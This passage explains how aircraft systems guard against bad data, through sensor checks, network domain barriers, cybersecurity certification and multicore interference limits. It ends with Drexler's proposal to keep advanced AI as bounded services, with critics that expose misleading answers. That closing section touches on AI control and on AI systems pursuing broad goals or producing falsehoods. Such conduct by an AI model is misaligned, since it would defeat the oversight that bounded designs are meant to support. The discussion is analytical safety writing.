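The simplest check uses a validity flag that the sender attaches to each value, so it catches only errors that the sender has detected. The A330's flight control computers ignored any value that an ADIRU had marked as invalid. On flight 72, the faulty ADIRU marked its inertial data as invalid but its angle of attack as valid, because none of its self-tests could detect that type of error.

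Age checks, such as the refresh period on an ARINC 653 port, can miss old data if a relay copies an old reading into a new message, because the message itself is recent. The check can also stop working without affecting normal operation, as the 787 directive shows. Engineers can reduce that risk by periodically sending a deliberately old test message and confirming that the receiver rejects it.

Range limits reject values that are physically impossible or far outside normal flight. The limits must be wide enough to accept values that occur in real emergencies, when the data matter most, so a false angle of 15° might pass even though it could trigger a strong response in cruise.

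Rate limits reduce the effect of sudden jumps. Suppose a computer reads a sensor 25 times a second and lets the value it uses change by at most 0.2° each time. A spike that lasts 0.4 seconds covers ten readings, so it can shift the value by no more than 2°, however large it is. But if the real angle rises by 10° in one second, the computer needs two seconds to catch up. A tighter limit protects better against spikes but slows the response to a real stall. It also prolongs any error that gets past it, as it did on flight 72.

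Voting compares several sources, so a single false reading has no effect when the median is used. For example, the median of 2°, 2° and 50° is 2°. But if two sources give the same false reading, as in 2°, 26° and 26°, the median is 26°, and a computer that rejects outliers would discard the only correct source. Airbus knew that two matching errors could defeat the A330's checks in this way, but judged simultaneous failures of two air data sources extremely improbable. That judgement is reasonable for independent hardware failures but less reliable if the sources share a design or a location, like the two sensors on the right of the fuselage. Computers that vote separately also need to receive the same values, or they may reach different results, as happens with Byzantine faults.

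Using different types of equipment makes matching errors less likely. The 777's backup unit has a different type of gyroscope from the ADIRU, and its acceleration measurements helped limit the upset on flight 124. But the backup calculates airspeed from the same pressure measurements as the ADIRU, so a blocked pressure tube could cause errors in both. The ATSB describes two Boeing 757 crashes in 1996 that followed similar blockages. One killed 189 people after a blockage in a tube that measures airspeed, and the other killed 70 after blockages in the ports that measure outside air pressure.

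If a receiver has only two sources and they disagree, it can't tell from them alone which is right. It may do better to check them against a different kind of measurement. If the reported angle of attack jumps to 50° while the aircraft continues at a steady height and speed, the jump is almost certainly false. When the crew of flight 124 could no longer trust their displays, they made a similar comparison by asking air traffic control for the aircraft's groundspeed and altitude.

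## Separating passenger, airline and flight-critical networks, from 2007

Range limits, voting and age checks protect a function against accidental errors in its data. Once airliners had internet links and passenger networks, designers also had to consider people who might deliberately send wrong data. They mainly responded by grouping the aircraft's networks into domains and controlling what passes between them.

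### The three domains

ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network, Part 5, Network Domain Characteristics and Interconnection* (2005) defines each domain by the services it provides, the security it gives its functions, and the connections it needs. The table follows the description in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), a review by the US Government Accountability Office.

| Domain | What runs in it | What has to cross its boundary |
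|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | Flight controls, flight management, navigation, air traffic control functions, cabin environment, smoke detection | Position and equipment condition go out; flight plans, weather and new software come in |
| Airline information services | Electronic flight bags (the pilots' digital charts and manuals), fault monitoring, maintenance systems, airport communications | Equipment condition comes in from the control domain; flight status goes on to the cabin |
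| Passenger information and entertainment | Films, the moving map, internet access, cabin lighting, galley equipment | Position comes in for the map; internet traffic goes both ways |

ARINC puts passengers' own devices in a fourth domain. Aircraft don't always follow the scheme closely, and GAO calls the domains an aid to discussion.

The moving map is the easy case because it needs data from the control domain but sends nothing back. Maintenance is harder because mechanics need to read fault messages from the avionics and load new software into them, so the boundary must allow some traffic in both directions. Electronic flight bags once had no connection to the flight control domain in flight, but by 2020 vendors were developing versions that could send instructions directly to the flight management system.

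### What each kind of barrier assumes

The simplest barrier is an air gap, meaning no connection between the networks. With an air gap, the passengers' moving map would need its own satellite navigation receiver, and passengers could not share the aircraft's satellite link with the crew.

A one-way link, such as the ARINC 429 bus, which dates from 1977, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, but that hardly matters for a map that gets a new position soon afterwards. A "read-only" rule in the software of a two-way network is a weaker barrier, because a bug or a wrong setting could open the return path.

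Traffic that must reach the avionics has to pass through a firewall or a gateway. A firewall checks each message against a list of rules and forwards the messages that match. A gateway extracts the expected values from a message and writes them into a new message for the other network, without forwarding the original.

| Barrier | What it blocks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | All network traffic | Nobody bridges the gap with a laptop, a memory card or a new cable |
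| One-way link | Everything in the return direction | The hardware really has no return path, and no function needs one |
| Firewall | Traffic that its rules don't allow | The rules are right, the firewall's own software is sound, and allowed traffic is harmless |
| Gateway | Messages in unexpected formats, and anything hidden in the original message | The program that reads untrusted messages has no exploitable bugs |
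| Weight-on-wheels switch | Software loading in flight | The software that mechanics load on the ground is genuine |

None of these barriers checks whether the data it allows through is correct. A one-way link from the avionics to the cabin protects the avionics completely from the cabin, but it would still pass a wrong position to the cabin map. A gateway into the avionics would pass a false flight plan if it was correctly formatted.

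### The 787's special conditions

When Boeing applied for certification of the 787 in March 2003, no US requirement covered its networks. Earlier airliners had kept passenger systems on isolated networks. The 787's design connected passenger systems, through electronics and software, to networks that also served functions needed for safe flight.

The FAA deals with a gap like this by issuing special conditions, which are extra rules for one aircraft design. It proposed a set for the 787 in April 2007 and signed the final version that December. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) explains that neither the agency's regulations nor its safety assessment methods covered unauthorised access to an aircraft's data buses and servers. Under the rule, the design "shall prevent all inadvertent or malicious changes" to the control and airline domains, and all adverse effects on them, from anywhere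 in the passenger domain. A companion rule, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), covers access from outside the aircraft.

Airbus objected to the word "all". It argued that threats change too quickly for any manufacturer to show that a design would prevent every one of them for the life of an aircraft. Only complete physical separation would satisfy such a rule, and Airbus considered that unworkable because some communication is always necessary. It proposed that manufacturers assess each security risk and reduce the unacceptable ones.

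The FAA agreed that its wording meant zero allowance but denied that this required physical separation. It replied that technology existed for sharing resources without giving unauthorised users a way to do harm. It kept the wording and worked out with Boeing what evidence would be enough for the 787. The pilots' union ALPA wanted crews to be able to cut off passengers' connections, but the FAA left that choice to the designer.

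Airbus had the stronger argument about proof. A manufacturer can prove that a cable has no return path, but not that every firewall and gateway program will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. So in practice, the detailed evidence that the FAA and Boeing agreed on mattered more than the absolute wording.

Airbus also pointed out that the rule did not protect the control domain from the airline domain, which might include portable flight bags. The FAA replied that other rules dealt with that boundary. The 2019 dispute about the 787 centred on the same boundary.

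### Why an adversary changes the analysis

Engineers can estimate the rate of random faults from service records and tests, then compare it with a limit such as one in a billion per flight hour. They cannot do this for attacks, because the likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to attack, what they know and what they can reach, all of which can change quickly even if the aircraft does not.

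An attacker also looks for the weak point. Suppose a gateway fails only when a message contains one particular 64-bit pattern. If random messages arrived at 1,000 per second, the pattern would turn up about once in

2⁶⁴ / (1,000 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25) ≈ 585 million years

A safety engineer could reasonably ignore that. Someone who has studied the gateway's code can put the pattern in the first message.

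Multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers also works badly against an attacker, because it assumes that the barriers fail independently. An attacker who knows a flaw in each barrier can exploit one after the other, so once the first has failed, the chance that the second fails is close to 1. The second barrier is still worth having, because the attacker has to find two flaws instead of one. If both barriers run the same software, however, the attacker may need to find only one.

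Several protections against accidental errors are also much weaker against deliberate attacks. A CRC catches most random corruption, but anyone who forges a message can calculate the correct CRC for it. Detecting a forgery requires a cryptographic check using a key the forger doesn't have. Voting among three identical units helps little if the same attack works on all three. AFDX policing still limits how much a hijacked computer can send, but an attacker can stay within the limit or exploit a physical effect that the network's designers did not model. *PCSPOOF* demonstrates the second method on Time-Triggered Ethernet.

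A clean record is also weaker evidence about attacks than about random failures. The rule that T hours without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/T assumes a constant rate, which attacks may not have. Years without a successful attack may mean that the defences are good, or only that nobody capable has tried.

### Security standards since the 787

RTCA, which published DO-178 and DO-297, developed separate standards for security. DO-326A (2014) sets out a process that runs alongside the safety assessment. The applicant identifies what an attacker could reach, works out how serious the effect on the aircraft could be, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. DO-356A (2018) gives methods for doing this. Engineers judge how difficult an attack would be instead of using a failure rate, based on factors such as the expertise, equipment and access it would take.

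These judgements are more subjective than a measured failure rate, and two competent teams could disagree about them. But engineers have to write down which attackers and entry points they considered, so a reviewer can look for omissions.

EASA turned the approach into a general requirement for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, which took effect in January 2021. Applicants must protect systems and networks from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety, by identifying, assessing and, where necessary, reducing the risks. This is much closer to what Airbus asked for in 2007 than to the FAA's "prevent all" requirement.

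### The 2015 claims about entering controls from a seat

In April 2015, FBI agents met the security researcher Chris Roberts as he left a United Airlines flight. UPI (2015) reports that he had posted a tweet suggesting that he might have hacked into the entertainment system. Runway Girl Network's *Boeing, IFE experts hit back at hacker claims in FBI report* (2015) describes a far more serious claim, made public in the FBI's application for a search warrant. According to the FBI, Roberts said that he had entered entertainment systems 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014, and that on one flight he had gone on to change code in the thrust management computer and make one engine "climb", which moved the aircraft sideways.

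Boeing answered that entertainment systems receive position data and have communication links, but the design isolates them from critical systems. Peter Lemme, who chaired an industry committee on satellite communication standards, accepted that designers had separated some older ARINC 429 connections to the cabin less carefully than newer Ethernet domains. But he said those connections could not change the autopilot's or autothrottle's modes, and he called the story about the engine "inconceivable". Michael Planey, a consultant on cabin entertainment, doubted that anyone could have tampered with equipment at a seat so often without a passenger or flight attendant noticing. Pilots would also have noticed and reported an aircraft that moved without a command. Roberts reportedly said that the FBI's account lacked context, and gave no more details at the time.

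The evidence for the engine claim is an FBI agent's summary of what Roberts said. Neither side produced a flight recording, a crew report or a test to support it, so the summary is very weak evidence that anyone crossed from the cabin to the controls. The claim to have entered the entertainment system is easier to believe. Such systems are usually Level E, the level for software whose failure doesn't affect safety, so developers put little effort into assuring them. That rating is justified only if the boundary around the passenger domain holds.

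A year later, a team led by the US Department of Homeland Security tested an older Boeing 757 on the ground in Atlantic City. IOActive's *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (2019) reports that the team achieved a "remote, non-cooperative, penetration" of the aircraft within 48 hours. Boeing said it firmly believed that the test had found no vulnerabilities in the 757. The details were still classified in 2019, so outsiders could not tell which systems the team had entered or whether the breach could affect flight.

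### Santamarta's analysis of the 787

A 2019 paper from the security company IOActive is mainly about the 787. IOActive researcher Ruben Santamarta had found 787 software on a Boeing server that was open to the internet. He studied the part that runs the Crew Information System/Maintenance System, which sits between the outside world and the avionics.

IOActive describes three networks on the 787: an open network for passenger entertainment, satellite communication and airport wireless links, an isolated network for more trusted devices, and the common data network that connects the avionics. Separate modules control what passes between them. There is no air gap between the open network and the avionics network, so their separation depends on those modules working correctly.

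Santamarta found several memory-corruption flaws, in which unexpected data may cause a program to overwrite its own memory. The avionics computers run a partitioned ARINC 653 operating system, but the maintenance system, made by Honeywell, ran an ordinary version of VxWorks that was neither certified for avionics nor compliant with ARINC 653. IOActive argued that an attacker might use the flaws to reach the avionics network from a less trusted one.

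Boeing and Honeywell confirmed that the flaws were in the code. But Boeing told IOActive that it could not build a working attack and that other protections, which it did not explain, would stop one. The Register's *WTF is Boeing on?* (2019) reports that Boeing's engineers said they had checked in a laboratory and on an actual 787 that nobody could take control through these flaws. They also said that hardware filters let only data, not commands, pass between the networks, and that the bugs had since been fixed. Boeing called the presentation "irresponsible and misleading" and objected that IOActive had examined one part of the network without access to the rest.

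Santamarta conceded much of this. IOActive never tested an aircraft, and he told his audience, "We have confirmed the vulnerabilities, but not that they are exploitable." IOActive also did not know whether the critical units would reject software that lacked a valid digital signature. Such a check would block one of the more serious outcomes it described. It complained that Boeing had declined to share its test plan, its list of protections or even the software version it had tested. Santamarta writes on his own site, Reversemode (2022), that he signed the non-disclosure agreement Boeing asked for, and that no technical discussions followed.

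The published evidence shows flaws in a system on the boundary, but no working route to the avionics. A test on a complete aircraft is better evidence than a study of one program, but nobody outside Boeing could check how thorough the test was, and one team's failure to build an attack is weak evidence that a more skilled team would also fail. The filter also offers incomplete protection. Malformed data might trigger a bug in the receiving system, as The Register noted, and correctly formed data can also do harm, as the false angle-of-attack data did on Qantas flight 72.

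An attacker who reached the 787's avionics network would not automatically break the partitions on its main computers. Fixed routing tables and memory protection would still be in place, and the attacker would have to use the messages and software updates that those computers accept.

### GAO's review and the FAA's unfinished rule

GAO found in 2020 that manufacturers had built extensive protections and that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on an airliner's avionics. It criticized the FAA, which had not compared the security of avionics with its other safety priorities, trained its certification staff in the subject, issued guidance on independent testing, or made periodic testing part of its oversight of aircraft in service. FAA inspectors relied on the applicant to explain any security problems in system diagrams rather than looking for them on their own. They reviewed and returned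 the applicant's risk assessments.

Independent testers matter more for security than for most other testing, because a design team tends to test for the attacks it has already thought of. Airbus had let French, German and British government agencies attack its systems during development, but most of the manufacturers GAO spoke to did not routinely use outside testers. After Santamarta's claims, Boeing set up a formal way for researchers to report flaws.

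The FAA accepted five of GAO's six recommendations. It rejected regular independent tests on aircraft in service because a test could corrupt the aircraft's systems and make it unsafe. This is a good reason not to test aircraft that will soon carry passengers, but it doesn't apply to a laboratory copy. GAO has since closed all six recommendations as implemented, including the one the FAA rejected, because the FAA had reviewed its procedures and judged them sufficient.

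Slow repairs are another problem. Industry officials told GAO that changing one line of safety-critical flight software could take a year and cost about a million dollars because of the testing and review. These checks protect against new mistakes, but they also leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

GAO also described attacks that would not need to cross the boundary between cabin and cockpit networks, because the false data would arrive through a channel that the avionics are supposed to trust. ACARS, a radio data link, carries flight plans from the ground to the flight management system and does not verify who sent them. ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their positions, also does not verify the sender, so a false signal could make a "ghost" aircraft appear near a real one. The crew and air traffic controllers may notice that something is wrong, much as the crew of Malaysia Airlines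 flight 124 checked their displays against what controllers could see.

A 2018 law required the FAA to consider rules on these risks, and in 2020 officials expected to start rulemaking in June 2021. The FAA published its proposal, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, in August 2024. It would replace most special conditions on security with permanent requirements for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Like EASA's requirements, these would address intentional unauthorised electronic interactions.

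The FAA had still not finished the rule by mid-2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) noted on 1 June that the agency had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), published in July, still treats the rule as a proposal. GAO judged that the special conditions and the proposed rule together matched the practices it looked for, and again knew of no successful attack on avionics.

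Meanwhile the FAA continued to issue special conditions case by case. In June 2026 it issued them for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200, covering access from outside the aircraft. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) reports that the FAA also issued special conditions that month for a Honeywell modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet, covering access from inside. The draft AC 20-170A, which calls DO-297's cybersecurity guidance inadequate, likewise refers applicants to the standards set for their particular project. GAO had warned in 2020 that rules written for one aircraft at a time could lead to inconsistent protection.

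Some of the remaining gaps are physical. A firewall between the cabin and the avionics does not protect against someone who can plug into the network behind it. In February 2026 the FAA ordered owners of certain Bombardier aircraft to fit locks to network connections, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

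## Multicore processors and interference between partitions, from the 2010s

In a flight computer with a multicore processor, one partition can slow another down without sending it any message. Firewalls and gateways, which control the messages that reach the computer, don't prevent this.

A multicore processor has several cores on one chip, each of which can run its own program. Andersson and colleagues note that many chip vendors no longer sell single-core processors, and that multicore chips use less power and need less cooling. *A Complete Toolchain for an Interference-Free Deployment of Avionic Applications* (Girbal, Gracia Pérez and colleagues, 2015) adds that avionics relied for decades on each generation of cores being faster than the last, until chip makers began adding cores instead.

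### Why fixed windows are no longer enough

On a single core, a partition has the whole processor, including the caches and the path to memory, to itself during its windows in the major frame. The previous partition may leave data in the cache, but *On the Benchmarking of Partitioned Real-Time Systems* (Gohring de Magalhaes, Torres Aurora Dugo and colleagues, 2020) describes flushing the entire cache at each switch as a design recommendation for ARINC 653 systems.

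A four-core processor can run four partitions at once. The memory management unit still stops each partition from writing to another's memory, and the timer still ends each window on time. But the timer only divides up the time on each core, and the cores usually share a large cache, a memory controller, and an interconnect that carries data between the parts of the chip. If two cores need one of these at once, one has to wait. Lofwenmark and Nadjm-Tehrani (2015) therefore treat time partitioning as the property that multicore processors put back in question.

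Rushby judges partitioning by comparing a shared computer with separate ones. By that comparison, partitioning fails when the display software has to wait for the maintenance software's memory accesses, because a separate display computer with its own memory never had to wait for them.

### One memory request in a queue

Main memory consists of banks, each a grid of rows and columns. To read from a row, the memory controller first copies the whole row into a small buffer. If the next request is for another row in the same bank, the controller has to put the first row back before it can open the second. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical minimum of 45 to 65 nanoseconds between two such requests. Different banks can work largely in parallel.

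Suppose the displays from the earlier example run on core 1, with their usual window of 20 ms. Running alone, they need 14 ms to redraw the screen: 4.8 ms for 80,000 reads from one memory bank, made one after another at 60 ns each, and 9.2 ms for calculation. Now programs on other cores start reading different rows of the same bank. When a request from the displays arrives, one request from each of those cores is already waiting, and the controller serves those requests first.

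| Other cores using the bank | Time per read | Total for the displays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 ns | 14.0 ms | Finish on time |
| 1 | 120 ns | 18.8 ms | Finish on time |
| 2 | 180 ns | 23.6 ms | Overrun by 3.6 ms |
| 3 | 240 ns | 28.4 ms | Overrun by 8.4 ms |

In the last two cases, the timer stops the displays at 20 ms, which protects the next partition on core 1 but leaves the screen unfinished. The health monitor may record a missed deadline and restart the displays, even though their program has no fault.

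Real memory controllers don't serve the cores strictly in turn. Many favour requests for a row that is already open and save up writes to send in large batches. Both practices increase throughput, but they may make a single read wait behind many more than three requests.

### Typical slowdowns and engineered extremes

Avionics researchers measured this interference early. In *Assurance of Multicore Processors*, a Thales study for the FAA, Jean, Mutuel and Soulat (2020) credit Nowotsch with pioneering work on programs that flood a chip's interconnect. *Hybrid Avionics Integrated Architecture Demonstrator*, an Airbus presentation (Koppenhoefer, 2015), reports a test of maximum interference on the eight-core P4080 processor. Performance fell by a factor of about five when four cores accessed memory at once. If all four cores slowed down that much, together they would do 4/5 of the work of one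 core running alone.

Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, looked for the worst case on small commercial computer boards. They ran a test program on one core and up to three "attackers" on the others. Each attacker was a short loop that read or wrote its way through an array too large for the shared cache.

| Board | Program measured | Attackers | Execution time compared with running alone |
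|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Constant reads from the shared cache | Writing | Up to 346 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Computer vision benchmarks | Writing | Up to 81 times |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Small embedded benchmarks | Writing | Up to 5.4 times |
| Odroid XU4 (Cortex-A15 cores) | Both sets of benchmarks | Writing | Up to 8 times |
| Boards tested | Computer vision benchmarks | Reading | Up to 2.3 times |
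| Boards tested | Small embedded benchmarks | Reading | Less than 8 per cent longer |

The embedded benchmarks were affected less because most of their data fitted in the core's private cache. The vision programs used the shared cache far more often.

Simulations suggested that the cache's small writeback buffer was a likely cause of the extreme results. When a write misses the cache, the cache has to fetch a block from memory and may have to evict a modified one, which waits in this buffer. If the buffer fills, the cache stops accepting requests from any core, even for data it already holds. A read that normally takes a few processor cycles may then take hundreds.

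The same write attack had no significant effect on the older Raspberry Pi 2. Bechtel and Yun link the difference between the Pi 2 and the Pi 3 to the prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data before the program needs it. The prefetcher accounted for about 40 per cent of cache refills on the Pi 3 and about 13 per cent on the Pi 2.

The 346-fold figure is a poor guide to ordinary flight software, which doesn't write to memory continuously. The results for reading attackers are closer to ordinary interference, but those attackers also did nothing except access memory. The extremes still matter for safety as well as security, because robust partitioning has to hold when an application misbehaves. A program stuck in a loop that overwrites a large array would behave much like the attackers.

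Newer memory has not removed the worst case. Sullivan and colleagues measured how much data four computers could move when every request went to a different row of the same bank. The results were 0.9 to 1.3 gigabytes per second (GB/s), although the computers' peak rates ranged from 12.8 to 204.8 GB/s. At 60 ns per request and 64 bytes per request, the limit is

64 bytes / 60 ns ≈ 1.07 GB/s

Manufacturers have raised the peak mainly by adding banks that work in parallel, which doesn't help when everyone needs the same one.

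### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to switch off all but one core. The single-core argument then applies again, but the manufacturer pays for a multicore chip and gives up most of its speed.

Another option is to leave the cores on but run only one partition at a time. Girbal and colleagues point out that if no two tasks that use main memory could run together, nothing would run in parallel. In their alternative, each task copies its inputs into a private memory beside its core, calculates using only that memory, and then sends out its results. Calculations on different cores can overlap, but only one core at a time can copy inputs or send results.

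If four tasks each need 1 ms to read, 8 ms to calculate and 1 ms to write, running them one at a time takes 40 ms. With separate phases on four cores, the reads finish at 1, 2, 3 and 4 ms, the calculations at 9, 10, 11 and 12 ms, and the last write at 13 ms. That is about three times as fast, and no two cores use the interconnect at once. But each program and its data have to fit in the private memory, and engineers have to adapt older software to move its data explicitly. Girbal and colleagues also assumed that only memory and input/output could cause interference, and left a full search for other causes outside their study.

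#### Dividing the cache

Engineers can divide a shared cache by giving each core its own memory addresses, which map to a separate part of the cache, so one core's data can't push out another's. Every program then has less cache to use.

On the Raspberry Pi 3, dividing the cache kept the test program's data in the cache but did not protect the program from interference. With three writing attackers, the share of its cache accesses that missed fell from 20.25 to 0.32 per cent, but it still ran hundreds of times slower than it did alone, because the whole cache was unavailable whenever the shared buffer was full. Seven of the eight benchmarks ran even more slowly with the cache divided.

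#### Limiting memory bandwidth

A bandwidth limit works much like traffic policing on an AFDX network. In MemGuard, an open-source program for Linux, each core has a budget of memory accesses for each short period, such as 1 ms. A hardware counter counts the accesses. If the core uses up its budget before the period ends, MemGuard stops it from running ordinary programs until the next one.

In the displays example, each request from another core can add at most 60 ns of delay. The displays have 6 ms to spare, so they can tolerate

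6 ms / 60 ns = 100,000 requests

from the other cores during their 20 ms window. At 64 bytes each, that is a combined limit of 320 megabytes per second (MB/s), or about 107 MB/s for each of three cores. On a computer with a peak of 12.8 GB/s, the three cores together could use only 2.5 per cent of it. The calculation also assumes that the memory bank is the only place where requests wait.

Bechtel and Yun modified MemGuard to limit reads and writes separately, because writes did more harm. Limiting each attacker to 50 MB/s of writes cut the slowdown in their worst case from about 346 times to 1.2 times. They could leave the read limit at 500 MB/s, and most benchmarks ran about as fast with these limits as without them.

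Shorter periods give finer control but interrupt the cores more often. An earlier study had found that resetting the budgets every 32 microseconds made a program take 1.79 times as long, even when it never reached its limit. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, traced most of this slowdown to the test, which had run the program on the core that handled the timer for all the others. On a different core, or with a newer version of MemGuard, the program took 1.05 to 1.09 times as long. Yun works on MemGuard, but the researchers behind the competing system took part in the new tests.

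#### Support in the hardware

Some processors can enforce such limits themselves. Intel's recent server chips can limit each program's memory bandwidth, for example, and some ARM interconnects let engineers set priorities.

A limit on total memory bandwidth wastes capacity because it has to be low enough to be safe even if every request goes to the same memory bank. Sullivan and colleagues designed a regulator that counts requests to each bank separately, so a program can use several banks, each at the permitted rate. In simulation, less important programs did 5.74 times as much work on average as they did under a limit on the whole memory, with the same protection for time-critical programs. The design is for an open-source processor, so an avionics manufacturer can't add it to a chip it already buys. Jean and colleagues noted in 2020 that 15 years of research on chips with predictable timing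 had produced several prototypes but no long-term production.

Engineers can also combine these methods. Sha, Caccamo and colleagues worked with Lockheed Martin and Rockwell Collins to try to make each core behave like a separate single-core processor, so that existing certification methods would still apply. *Real-Time Computing on Multicore Processors* reports that this bounded the interference between cores on the P4080.

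### What the regulators ask for

The Certification Authorities Software Team published its position on multicore processors, CAST-32A, in 2016. EASA turned it into formal guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA followed with AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Green Hills Software, a supplier of avionics operating systems, calls the two texts substantially identical.

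The guidance applies when a processor has at least two active cores and the hardware or any of its software is Level A, B or C. It does not apply between cores that run the same program in lockstep so that their outputs can be compared. It also does not cover systems that move applications between cores in flight, unless the applicant can show that the system's behaviour remains predictable, for example because it chooses among arrangements approved in advance.

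Both agencies define an interference channel as a platform property that may cause interference between applications or tasks. Shared caches, memory, interconnects and peripherals are the obvious sources. Interference can do more than cause delays, because an interconnect may reorder requests from different cores, and programs that share data may then read inconsistent values.

At Levels A and B, the applicant has to:

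- identify the interference channels and verify the chosen means of dealing with them;
- verify that the software's combined demand never exceeds what the processor and its interconnect can supply;
- verify that every program works correctly and has enough time with all the software running;
- detect and contain failures within the processor.

Engineers don't have to mitigate an interference channel if it can't affect the software in the final configuration. They have to treat any channel they discover later in the project in the same way as the rest. At Level C, an applicant may skip the interference analysis if the safety assessment does not call for robust partitioning, but then has to test all the software together.

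As under DO-297, the main benefit of robust partitioning is that applications can be tested separately. On a multicore processor, the applicant also has to show that no partition exceeds its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are busy or idle. The applicant may then test each application and determine its worst-case execution time (the longest it can take) without all the other software running. Otherwise, the applicant may separately test only those applications for which it has dealt with the interference. It has to test the rest on the real processor with all the software installed.

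In CAST-2's terms, this is safe rather than strict protection, so the displays may take up to, for example, 19 ms when other programs run alongside them. A supplier can still add an application on another core without retesting the displays, provided the application stays within the limits on which that maximum is based.

A later change to the system could undermine those limits. The British regulator suggested adding a note to the European draft saying that anyone who modifies the system must either show that the partitioning still holds or do the full testing skipped the first time (CAA, 2020). EASA's final text has no such note in its section on separate testing.

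### Finding every channel

An applicant can verify a remedy for each channel on its list, but showing that the list is complete is much harder. Manufacturers of commercial processors keep many details confidential. According to Lynx, another software supplier, Thales had already pointed out in a 2012 study for EASA that a processor's internal mechanisms are difficult to uncover. The FAA prefers tests on the real chip to simulations because a simulation may not represent mechanisms that only the manufacturer knows about.

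Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, built a model of the Raspberry Pi 4 from its available documents and used it to search for interference channels. They found the channels they expected in the shared cache, bus and memory, but also found some in the private caches. On this chip, any data in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core pushes a block out of the shared cache, the private copy is removed too. The researchers had too little documentation on devices such as the graphics processor, so they represented each one as a single block that could both send and receive requests. Such a model can show possible interference, but not how the device handles competing requests internally.

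Research also suggests that lists of interference channels tend to be incomplete. Dividing the cache, which had seemed a natural way to isolate programs, left other channels open. Researchers found that the registers tracking cache misses could fill up and block every core, and Bechtel and Yun found that the writeback buffer could do the same. Their *Cache Bank-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Multicore ARM Processors* identified another channel, contention for banks within the cache, which slows programs even when the cache is divided.

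Testing can reveal a slowdown even if nobody knows its cause, but Jean and colleagues argue that even the manufacturer of a commercial multicore chip can't test it exhaustively. Trying every combination of 50 test programs on four cores would require 50⁴ = 6.25 million runs, which would take almost 12 years at one minute each. Those runs would still cover only 50 patterns of use per core.

One shortcut is to stress every shared resource as hard as possible and allow for the largest slowdown. This allowance doesn't depend on which applications the computer will run, but it may be too large to use. With the factor of five from the Airbus test, the displays would need 14 × 5 = 70 ms for a redraw they have to repeat every 50 ms. Jean and colleagues propose instead using test programs that resemble the real applications' use of each resource. This gives smaller allowances, but they hold only for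 similar applications, and suppliers may not know the details of that resource use, or be willing to share them, early enough.

A strict limit on each core's traffic seems easier to defend than a long list of channels, because it restricts faulty programs as well as normal ones. But the limit has to apply to the right kind of traffic. A single limit on cache misses treats reads and writes alike, and Bechtel and Yun found that writes could do far more harm.

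The FAA and EASA also suggest a "safety net" outside the processor, which does not depend on identifying the cause of a problem. Freitag built one for the P4080 in a doctoral project, using a separate chip to track a critical program's progress. If the program fell too far behind, the chip slowed or repeatedly paused the cores that were interfering with it. This can handle interference from a channel that nobody had listed, if the delay is detected early enough for the program to catch up before its deadline.

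## The claim that boundaries between AI services would confine errors, from 2019

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes organising advanced AI as a large collection of systems with bounded tasks, which he calls comprehensive AI services. This arrangement resembles a federated aircraft rather than the single agent researchers had often pictured, which improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

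An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a client, who may be a person or another AI system. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that a service does its job in limited time with limited resources. His favourite example is translation, where the job ends once the service has translated the text. A good translator may need to know a lot of chemistry and history, but it has no goal beyond the text it is translating. Services can call other services, and development services can build new ones when a client needs something that no existing service can do. The collection as a whole could therefore do anything a general agent could do.

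Drexler mainly wants to avoid an AI system that acts on broad goals of its own. Several of his arguments also apply to ordinary errors and resemble the case for separate computers in aircraft.

### How dividing AI could contain faults

Suppose a factory uses three services to maintain its pumps. A translator turns a German manual into English, a planner writes work instructions from the translation, and a checker reviews the instructions.

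Drexler expects AI developers to keep using modularity and encapsulation, two established principles of software engineering. Modularity means dividing a system into parts with definite functions, and encapsulation means hiding the inside of each part so that other parts can use it only through its interface. If the planner can only send text to the translator and receive text back, a crash inside the translator can affect the planner only through a missing or bad translation. Developers can also replace the translator without rewriting the planner.

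Designers can also limit what enters each service. A service can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages, so a limit at one boundary protects the services beyond it too. If the translator never receives the factory's payroll, it can't leak it to the planner. Designers can also separate learning from use, so that a service starts each job from the same saved state and carries nothing over from the last one. Some aircraft kernels could similarly restart a partition from a known state in every window.

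Developers can test a component such as a vision system on its own and reuse it in other systems, much as DO-297 lets applicants reuse evidence about a module. Developers can also have several services propose answers and others criticise them. Drexler argues that a misleading answer would then succeed only if no critic exposed it.

These are good reasons to expect a divided system to be easier to control than an undivided one. Limiting the information a service receives keeps it from revealing the rest, but this does less to contain errors than it may seem to, because the service can still produce a falsehood by itself and send it on.

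### Who makes the stronger claim?

Drexler expects "unintended, perverse interactions" among some services to be routine, and he does not claim that boundaries alone would confine errors. He accepts that stable, well-optimised components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways in some combinations, but thinks developers could deal with this more easily than with a self-modifying agent. He lists possible controls but says he isn't asserting that any of them is necessary or sufficient.

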